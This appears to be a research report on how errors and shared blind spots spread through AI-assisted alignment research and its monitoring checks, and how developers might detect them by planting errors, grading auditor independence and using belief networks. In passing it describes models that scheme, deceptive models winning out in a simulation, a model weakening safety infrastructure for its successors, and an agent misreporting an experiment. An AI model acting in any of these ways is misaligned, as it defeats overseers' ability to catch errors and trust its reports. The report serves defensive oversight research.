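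Subliminal learning is real, but it is not yet strong evidence that models inherit research errors. The experiments concern favourite animals and simple dispositions, and none tests whether a reviewer can pass on a mistaken belief, such as the belief that a certain honesty test is valid. Such a belief can also spread openly, through papers and verdicts. The experiments matter most for a developer that plans to clean up its training data, because they show that models can inherit traits from data in which a reader would find nothing wrong.

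### Monitoring code written by earlier models

Code can carry an error forward more easily than a paper can, because later agents may run it without reading it. In the earlier example, the name of a test file reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. If later agents copied that file as a template, every new model would get the same hint.

The review of DeepMind's safety case comes closest to describing how an undetected error could pass from one model generation to the next. The reviewers identify ways in which a deployed model could weaken a company's safety infrastructure and leave weaknesses for a successor to exploit. A misaligned model might do this deliberately, but it could also happen through organisational drift, as staff come to rely too much on AI. The reviewers developed these scenarios through brainstorming and present no case in which one has occurred.

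Earlier findings on programs and tests written by language models suggest that monitoring code written by models would also have correlated faults. Developers already use models to monitor copies of the same model, as Chen and colleagues did. But no published study appears to have measured how often faults in AI-written monitoring code reach a later generation of models, or how long they last.

### What happens over repeated rounds

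Nobody appears to have directly observed errors compounding across generations of alignment research. In the closest experiments, researchers repeat a training step on one model and look for changes in its behaviour.

Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round in which the trained students wrote new lists for judging. The effect grew by 42% to 65% when the researchers trained the students to imitate the selected lists, but shrank by 28% to 87% when they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one list over another. The only result given in the abstract is that the traits strengthen. The students never became judges, so the experiment leaves out the step in which a model that has absorbed a bias reviews its successor.

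*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that models trained repeatedly on their own outputs can become increasingly misaligned even when the process looks harmless. In one control, the researchers kept the teacher in its original state, so it supplied the same 20 safe answers throughout. The model did not become more willing to comply with harmful requests. This suggests that the problem comes from updating the teacher, which also happens when each generation trains the next. The result may not extend to errors in checking research, however, because complying with a harmful request is very different from misjudging an experiment.

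Slow changes are easy to miss if a developer compares each model only with the one before. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for self-improving systems, instead measures how far each version has moved from the first, so that short-term fluctuations don't hide long-term drift. This could reveal errors that accumulate or amplify across generations, but not an error that the first model already had and later models kept unchanged, because that error would cause no drift.

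### Can iteration correct the errors?

There is a reasonable case that errors will not compound. Some may cancel out, more capable models may find old mistakes, and replication and real-world use may expose many of the rest.

The argument that errors cancel out is the weakest of these. It works if errors are equally likely to make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and if researchers check both kinds of result with equal care, which they may not do. Suppose there are 50 errors in each direction. If researchers check alarming results closely and find 80% of the errors that make a model look dangerous, but find only 20% of those that make it look safe, 10 errors of the first kind and 40 of the second remain. Choosing the best-scoring methods has a similar effect, because it favours errors that raise the score.

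The argument that more capable successors will catch old errors is much stronger. AI agents can re-check old research with little effort, and a new model may notice a flaw that its predecessor could not. Suppose each generation adds ten errors that its own checks miss, and the next generation finds and corrects 60% of all existing errors. The number of errors then levels off at about 17. But if all later generations share a blind spot that hides one of every ten new errors, those hidden errors increase by one per generation without limit, while the others level off at 15.

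The disagreement is therefore partly about whether greater capability removes shared blind spots. It may well remove those that come from a lack of knowledge or skill, but it is less likely to remove those that come from human raters' biases or from earlier verdicts, since a more capable model can learn those biases and verdicts more accurately. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which is a reason for caution, though errors in the answer keys may explain part of the similarity.

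*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives the optimists some conditional support. It treats models as a population that passes on traits with variation, while tests determine which models survive. Only the scenario that combined increasingly capable evaluators with adaptive tests significantly improved all three of the paper's measures. In most of the others, deceptive models with high scores came to dominate the population. The simulation is mainly about deception and its results depend on its assumptions, but it suggests that better models alone may not be enough if the tests stay the same.

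Replication can correct an error if the second study doesn't rely on the same mistake. Many agents could rerun the flawed honesty test and get the same score, and each matching score would make the result look more secure. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that even a field that corrects its errors doesn't necessarily improve all the time. At a given moment, most alignment research could be wrong without anyone being able to tell. Eventual correction is little help to a developer that has to decide on a particular date whether to deploy a model.

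The two sides differ most at deployment. Real-world use often exposes errors that testing missed, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks safe feedback, because the event that reveals the error could be the catastrophe that the assessment was supposed to rule out. Conventional software shows how much damage an error can do before people discover it through use. The review of DeepMind's safety case cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a 2012 software deployment that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. In both cases the damage had begun before anyone discovered the error, though the rest of the world could recover from it.

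The claim that there is no safe feedback is too strong for today's models. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. A developer can deploy such models, learn from their failures and correct the research behind them. The Institute's argument therefore holds only if some important errors stay hidden until a model is capable enough to cause serious harm.

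The optimists have to assume that errors cause noticeable but minor trouble first, and that someone traces the trouble to its source. In the earlier example, a developer might catch Agent 2 misreporting an experiment and train it not to do so again, without suspecting the honesty test. The developer would then still use that test on Agent 3.

Suppose that, in the toy model, deployment harmlessly reveals nine out of ten new errors and the developer removes them before they affect the next generation. The chance that at least one error escapes this correction in ten generations then falls from 18% to about 2% if the chance per generation is constant, and from 60% to about 8% if it grows by 30% each generation. If deployment reveals only errors that the developer's own checks would have caught anyway, the chances remain 18% and 60%.

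## Finding and reducing shared blind spots

A developer can look for shared blind spots before deployment by planting known errors in research and counting how many get past every check. If it waits for deployment to reveal them, it may find them too late.

### Planting errors and counting joint misses

The developer plants errors in copies of research that it believes to be sound. It then runs every check on the copies, in the same order and with the same instructions as in real use, and records which errors each check misses. The share of planted errors that every check misses is a direct estimate of the joint miss rate, so the developer doesn't have to assume that the checks are independent and multiply their individual miss rates.

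Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, ran a small version of this on scientific data with 140 injected faults. The two checks were an AI auditor and a validator, a program that tests data against rules taken from the data's documentation. Dong's totals imply the following counts.

| | Auditor flagged | Auditor missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator flagged | 45 | 47 | 92 |
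| Validator missed | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| Total | 65 | 75 | 140 |

If the two had missed faults independently, they would have had about 26 misses in common. They had 28, which makes phi about 0.07. That is much closer to independence than most pairs of AI judges described earlier were, although with only 140 faults the true phi could plausibly be 0.2.

A developer could estimate the number of undetected errors from real reviews, without planting any, but the estimate will be too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Biologists estimate a fish population by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The developer would treat two reviewers' findings as the two catches, which the method assumes are independent. In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, one reviewer caught 56 and the other 64, with 35 in common. The fish formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102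 errors in total, which would leave 17 undetected, but the reviewers had missed 65.

Tests with planted errors can also mislead if they are carelessly designed. *CrossAudit*, a 2026 paper on the auditing system that Dong used, describes a trial with 43 defects planted in 20 of 30 documents. The paper withdraws the claim that the auditors were blind to the answers, partly because anyone could derive the answer key from the public program that planted the defects.

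The experiment also needs unaltered copies, because a check that flags everything would catch every planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues had each system review an unaltered copy of every paper, and they put only four errors in each altered copy so that it would resemble a real paper. Most systems' false-alarm rates were below 10%, measured as the share of their flags on unaltered papers that were clearly wrong. The unaltered copies need checking too. When Dong read the auditor's flags on supposedly clean reports and data, some pointed to real defects introduced accidentally while Dong was building the test.

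A missed error doesn't always indicate a blind spot, since a reviewer may notice a problem and consider it minor. In another of Dong's experiments, AI auditors read programs that contained real bugs. An auditor from a different vendor than the model that wrote the programs blocked 30.0% of them in at least one of eight readings, while a stronger auditor from the same vendor as that model blocked only 3.6%. When Dong counted all findings, including minor ones, the order reversed: the first auditor reported something in 34.5% of the programs and the second in 59.1%. Some of those findings may have had nothing to do with the bug, and the second auditor also commented on more of the correct programs. Still, lowering a threshold is much easier than fixing a blind spot, so a developer should record minor findings as well as rejections.

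### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose that the true joint miss rate is r. The chance that none of n planted errors gets past the whole stack is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

If all the checkers miss the same error with probability r, the chance of seeing no joint misses in n planted errors is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A developer who sees no joint misses can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the joint miss rate is below about 3/n. A hundred planted errors can show only that the rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 planted errors if there are no joint misses, about 4,700 if there is one and about 6,300 if there are two.

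Existing experiments are far smaller than that. All eleven systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors that Litvak planted, which is compatible with a true rate of shared misses from about 3% to 14%.

Planting 3,000 errors is feasible if software does most of the reading. If the AI reviewers at the start of a stack miss 10% of the errors, only 300 reach the human expert at the end. If the expert catches all 300, the stack has missed none of the 3,000. The developer would have to mix the flawed papers with sound ones, or the expert would soon learn that every paper contains an error.

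The 3/n bound also assumes that the planted errors are separate draws from the errors that occur in practice. An agent could produce 3,000 errors by writing 30 variants of each of 100 basic mistakes. If the stack either catches all the variants of a mistake or misses them all, the test contains only 100 separate errors, and the bound rises from 0.1% back to 3%.

A more serious limitation is that people can plant only the errors they think of. Litvak worked from a list of 62 types of error, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. One correction Litvak considers is to scale up the number of errors reviewers find. If they catch only 10% of the planted errors of some type, real papers probably contain ten times as many as they report. Litvak points out that this fails for a type that no system catches, because there is nothing to scale up. The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues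 leaves out missing controls and inadequate experiments, because it is hard to judge objectively whether a reviewer has caught one.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two experiments that could widen the range. In one, a red team prompts an agent to hide errors in a body of research, a blue team looks for them with AI help, and the researchers catalogue the errors it misses. If both teams use the same model, it may never plant mistakes that it doesn't recognise as mistakes. The other uses research that people completed after the model's training cutoff, so the answers exist but the model can't have read them. This would expose agents to mistakes that arise naturally, but only those that people have since discovered.

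### What different kinds of evidence still share

A check that relies on different evidence may catch errors that the other checks all miss, but even very different checks have some things in common.

Executed tests come closest to a separate source of evidence. Dong used a program to trace every number in a research report back to its source. The program flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own results files or logs, but none of the 25 in which the same false result appeared in the report, results files and logs. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and identified the actual fault in 21. The program only compares records, so it can't detect a false result that is consistent across them, but a reader who knows what a plausible result looks like sometimes can.

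Tests still depend on somebody's idea of what the program should do. In Dong's study, auditors from three model families all passed the same 57 buggy programs. Two AI raters judged that the specification left the correct behaviour open in 44 of them, but this figure is uncertain because one rater was the agent that had run the study. Ghanem and Al-Bander also apply their warning about shared software connectors to checking programs.

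The errors of tests and AI judges can overlap as much as the errors of two AI judges. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI judges and part of a test suite assess the same 3,241 programs. The average correlation between the tests' errors and a judge's was 0.31, compared with 0.28 between two judges. On a smaller set of harder problems, the correlation between tests and judges was about zero.

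A tool also has to run to count as a check. In the study by Zubeldia and colleagues, an agent had access to the archive that held the cited papers, but its logs show that it never fetched one. On the astrophysics papers, it caught far fewer citation errors than the system that had to retrieve the cited papers.

Formal proof can almost eliminate arguments that are persuasive but invalid. A proof assistant is a program that rejects a proof unless every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. But somebody has to translate a claim such as "this model is honest" into definitions. If the author and the reviewers share a mistaken idea of honesty, the proof may be valid and still establish the wrong thing. Also, few claims in alignment research are precise enough to prove.

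Asking an agent to predict what an experiment will show is useful because the result later proves the prediction right or wrong, regardless of any reviewer's opinion. However, the prediction and the research can still depend on the same instrument, such as the flawed honesty test in the earlier example. The most informative predictions are about how a model will behave after deployment, and those results arrive too late to inform the decision to deploy it.

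Human experts share none of an AI reviewer's software, and an expert who records a verdict first can't be swayed by the AI's. But the expert and the AI can still miss the same errors for the other reasons described earlier. They read the same write-up, rely on the same concepts from the field and find some of the same errors hard to spot, and the AI may have learned blind spots from human ratings. To measure how much the AI's verdict influences the experts, a developer could show it to a random half of them and compare the joint miss rates of the two groups.

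A model of another lineage has a different base model, training data and feedback, not just a different vendor. Kohli found that errors were only slightly less correlated between model families than within them. Outsiders usually can't tell how much two models share, so Ghanem and Al-Bander would give little credit for independence when a vendor withholds that information. Whatever the vendor discloses, the developer can plant errors and measure how often both models miss the same ones.

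### A test result as one vote among seven

Shu's experiment shows that how a developer combines a new check with the old ones can matter as much as how different the new check is. Seven AI models wrote solutions to 463 Python problems, and seven other models judged each solution by reading it. A solution counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of the tests, and averaged the outcomes over which judge was replaced.

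Adding the tests raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3%, even though the effective number of votes barely changed (from 2.61 to 2.57, a difference well within chance). All of the gain came from the 16% of solutions on which the judges had split 4–3, where accuracy rose by 11.2 points.

Replacing one vote on a seven-judge panel can overturn a 4–3 majority but not a 5–2 one. Of the panel's 569 errors, 370 were on solutions where at least five judges agreed, so replacing a single vote could not have corrected them, however accurate the new vote was.

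The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, more often than the panel with or without them. The comparison favors the tests, because they were a subset of the tests that defined the right answer, so they could miss bugs but never reject a correct solution. About 19.6% of the solutions were buggy and the tests gave the wrong verdict on 12.4%, so they caught roughly 37% of the bugs. Under majority voting, a solution that fails a test still passes if five judges approve it.

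A check with few false alarms should therefore have a veto. For developers who have to keep a panel, Shu recommends running the extra check only on close votes, since it can't change the other decisions. This is a sensible way to save money on a vote, but it means the extra check won't run on the 370 errors that the judges mostly agreed on.

Some checks are too expensive to run on everything, or raise too many false alarms to be allowed to reject work on their own. The developer should run these checks on a separate random sample of all accepted work, regardless of how the judges voted. If an expert reads 300 accepted results chosen at random and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that this expert would find errors in less than about 1% of accepted results.

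### When agreement is the warning sign

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) presents a procedure built around the errors that judges agree on. Three small open models judged short factual claims without looking anything up. The claims came from FEVER, a public collection of claims with supporting evidence, and the researchers altered a number or a name in half of them.

JuryProbe first uses a set of planted errors to estimate how much three judges' misses overlap. It calculates the average correlation between two judges' misses and the "lift", which is the number of errors that all three miss divided by the number expected under independence. The lift covers only errors that a stronger model could detect. The correlation was 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names, and the lift was 3.1 for numbers and 18 for names. Lift alone is a poor guide to danger, since all three judges missed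 15.9% of the altered numbers but only 3.1% of the altered names.

The panel counts as high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5 and chance is an unlikely explanation. Every claim that its majority accepts then goes to grounded verification, in which the same judges see the claim again with a trusted reference. On new claims, this reduced the share of false claims accepted from 42.7% to zero for numbers and from 11.9% to zero for names. Sending only the disagreements for verification left the share at 20.1% for numbers and 3.5% for names, because that method never re-examines a unanimous verdict.

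The zeros are a best case because the references directly contradicted the planted errors, so the judges only had to compare two sentences. When Zhou and Lin used a weak search tool to find evidence about scientific claims, the share of false claims accepted still fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 60% to about 30%. References also can't help with everything. When the false claims contradicted themselves, judges with a reference for every claim accepted 42 of 300.

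In every split that JuryProbe flagged as high-risk, it verified all accepted claims, as a developer could do without it. The calibration only decides whether this verification is needed, and relying on an old decision can be dangerous. In one test, the panel looked safe on obviously self-contradictory claims, but when these were replaced with claims containing altered numbers, it accepted 42.9% of the false ones. The rule would not have responded to the change without fresh labelled examples. Even with fresh examples, recalibration often missed a small shift, flagging the panel in only three of ten trials when one in ten false claims had an altered name.

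For research, the equivalent of a trusted reference might be an experiment's log or the full text of a cited paper. A developer could use these to verify every accepted claim about what happened in an experiment or what an earlier paper found. Claims about whether a benchmark measures honesty have no such reference.

### How much human labelling AI judges can save

Recalibration needs new labels, and expert labels are scarce. An AI reviewer could reduce the number needed. To estimate what share of its accepted results are flawed, a developer could have the AI judge all of them and experts judge a random sample, then use the sample to correct the AI's estimate. If the AI's verdicts cost nothing and have a correlation of ρ with the experts', the developer needs only 1 − ρ² times as many expert labels for a given precision as it would without the AI.

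*Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI judges, cites work by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that puts a limit on this saving. According to its title, "LLM as judge won't beat twice the data" in evaluation at the frontier, meaning of the newest and strongest models. On this account, adding an AI judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels, so it can save no more than half of them.

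A simple case shows how such a limit can arise. Let q be the share of results that are flawed, with q below one half, and suppose that the AI's verdict is wrong equally often. The AI is most useful if all its errors are false alarms, and even then

ρ² = (1 − 2q) / (2(1 − q))

which is always less than one half. If 20% of results are flawed, the AI saves at most 37.5% of the labels. If half of its errors are missed flaws instead of false alarms, it saves only 14%.

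An AI reviewer that makes far fewer errors than the author can save more expert labeling, but a developer can't count on having one when the author is its newest model. If the reviewer shares a blind spot with the author and passes every result with a certain kind of flaw, just as it passes sound ones, its verdicts contain no information about how common that flaw is among the results it accepts. The developer can learn that only from the experts' labels.

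### Grading an auditor's independence

Planted errors measure the overlap between checks that a developer can test. For an outside audit, a regulator or customer may have only a description of who did the work and how. The independence-graded audit of Ghanem and Al-Bander turns that description into three scores, each from 0 to 3:

- who controls and pays the auditor
- how many AI components the auditor shares with the system under audit
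- who could have altered the audit's evidence without detection

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor uses the developer's model and relies on the agent's own account of its actions, the scores are 3, 0 and 0, so the grade is 0. Averaging would give 1, which is too generous because a failure on any one of the three can ruin the audit.

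The third score covers a weakness that the rest of the stack can easily share. If an agent's log is wrong, every check that reads it will be wrong too, however different the checks are. Tamper-proof records help, but they can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider that recorded the contents of thousands of web addresses, but 74 of the recordings stopped exactly at the software's size limit. Those records are authentic but cover only the beginning of each page, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also want auditors to state what each record leaves out.

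In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an outside firm that uses the developer's model family detects and reports 8.9% of missed faults in the worst case. An internal team with different models and tamper-proof records manages 51.6%. These figures follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose rather than measured, so they are not evidence of actual detection rates. The ranking is plausible for unintended errors but might not hold for an internal team under pressure to keep quiet. The calculations account for that pressure only by assuming that such a team reports 60% of what it finds.

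The overall grade is crude. Audits graded 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the same worst-case calculation, so a reader needs all three scores. More importantly, nobody has tested whether auditors with better scores on shared components miss fewer of the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose testing this with injected faults and panels of at least three auditors, because comparing auditors only in pairs can't show how many faults they all miss.

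### Belief networks for correlated evidence

Good checks don't help if the developer combines their results as though they were independent. Bowkis and colleagues mention one tool for avoiding this mistake, the Bayesian belief network, which Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2020 for mapping correlations among the evidence in a safety case. It is a causal network of the kind described earlier, with a table for each item giving its probability for every combination of values of its direct causes.

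The earlier example, in which ten papers share one assumption, can be represented as a small network. One item is whether Agent N+1 is scheming, another is whether the shared assumption is true, and arrows run from both to each of the ten test results. The tables contain the figures from that example. Given ten passes, the calculated chance of scheming is the same 2.4%, and the assessor doesn't have to remember that the papers are connected.

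The network also updates the probability that the assumption is false, which rises from 10% to about 12% after ten passes. It rises even though every result was reassuring, because a scheming model would almost never pass all ten tests unless the assumption were false. The passes are therefore weak evidence that the tests don't work.

An assessor can use the network to decide what to study next. Suppose a new experiment tests the assumption itself, and supports it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. A favourable result would lower the chance of scheming from 2.4% to about 0.6%.

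Networks have two serious weaknesses in this role. Their tables grow quickly, since a result that depends on ten yes-or-no assumptions needs 1,024 probabilities, most of which would be guesses. And a missing arrow implies that two items have no direct connection, even if the assessor simply didn't think of one. An assessor can use a network to keep track of known connections, but not to discover unknown ones. If an agent draws the diagram, it may leave out the assumptions it shares with the authors.

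### A more accurate check or a more different one

As an earlier example showed, a less accurate check can be the better addition if its misses overlap less with those of the existing check. If either of two checks can reject the work, what matters for safety is the second check's miss rate on the errors that the first one missed. Dividing the joint miss rate by m1 gives this as

m2 + phi × √(m2(1 − m2)(1 − m1) / m1)

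Suppose the existing check misses 20% of errors. A strong candidate misses only 10%, but its misses are correlated with those of the existing check, with a phi of 0.5. A weaker candidate misses 30%, but its misses are independent of the existing check's.

| Second check | Misses overall | Phi | Misses among what the first missed | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but similar | 10% | 0.5 | 40% | 8% |
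| Weak but different | 30% | 0 | 30% | 6% |

The weaker check is again the better addition, but the two candidates would be equally good if its phi were 0.11 instead of zero. With 100 planted errors, chance alone could easily shift the estimate of phi by that much, so a developer should not prefer a weaker check just because it looks different.

In Dong's data experiment, the AI auditor missed 54% of the faults and the validator missed only 34%, but the auditor caught 20 of the 48 faults that the validator missed. A second validator with the same miss rate as the first would have caught fewer than 20 of those if the phi between the two validators had been above about 0.37. A phi that high is quite likely for two programs written from the same documentation. The auditor also flagged 2.9% of the clean data, while the validator flagged none of it.

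These totals count every error equally. The weak candidate may be worth having even with a higher joint miss rate if it sometimes detects that a crucial experiment is missing, while the extra errors the strong candidate catches are mostly misquoted numbers.
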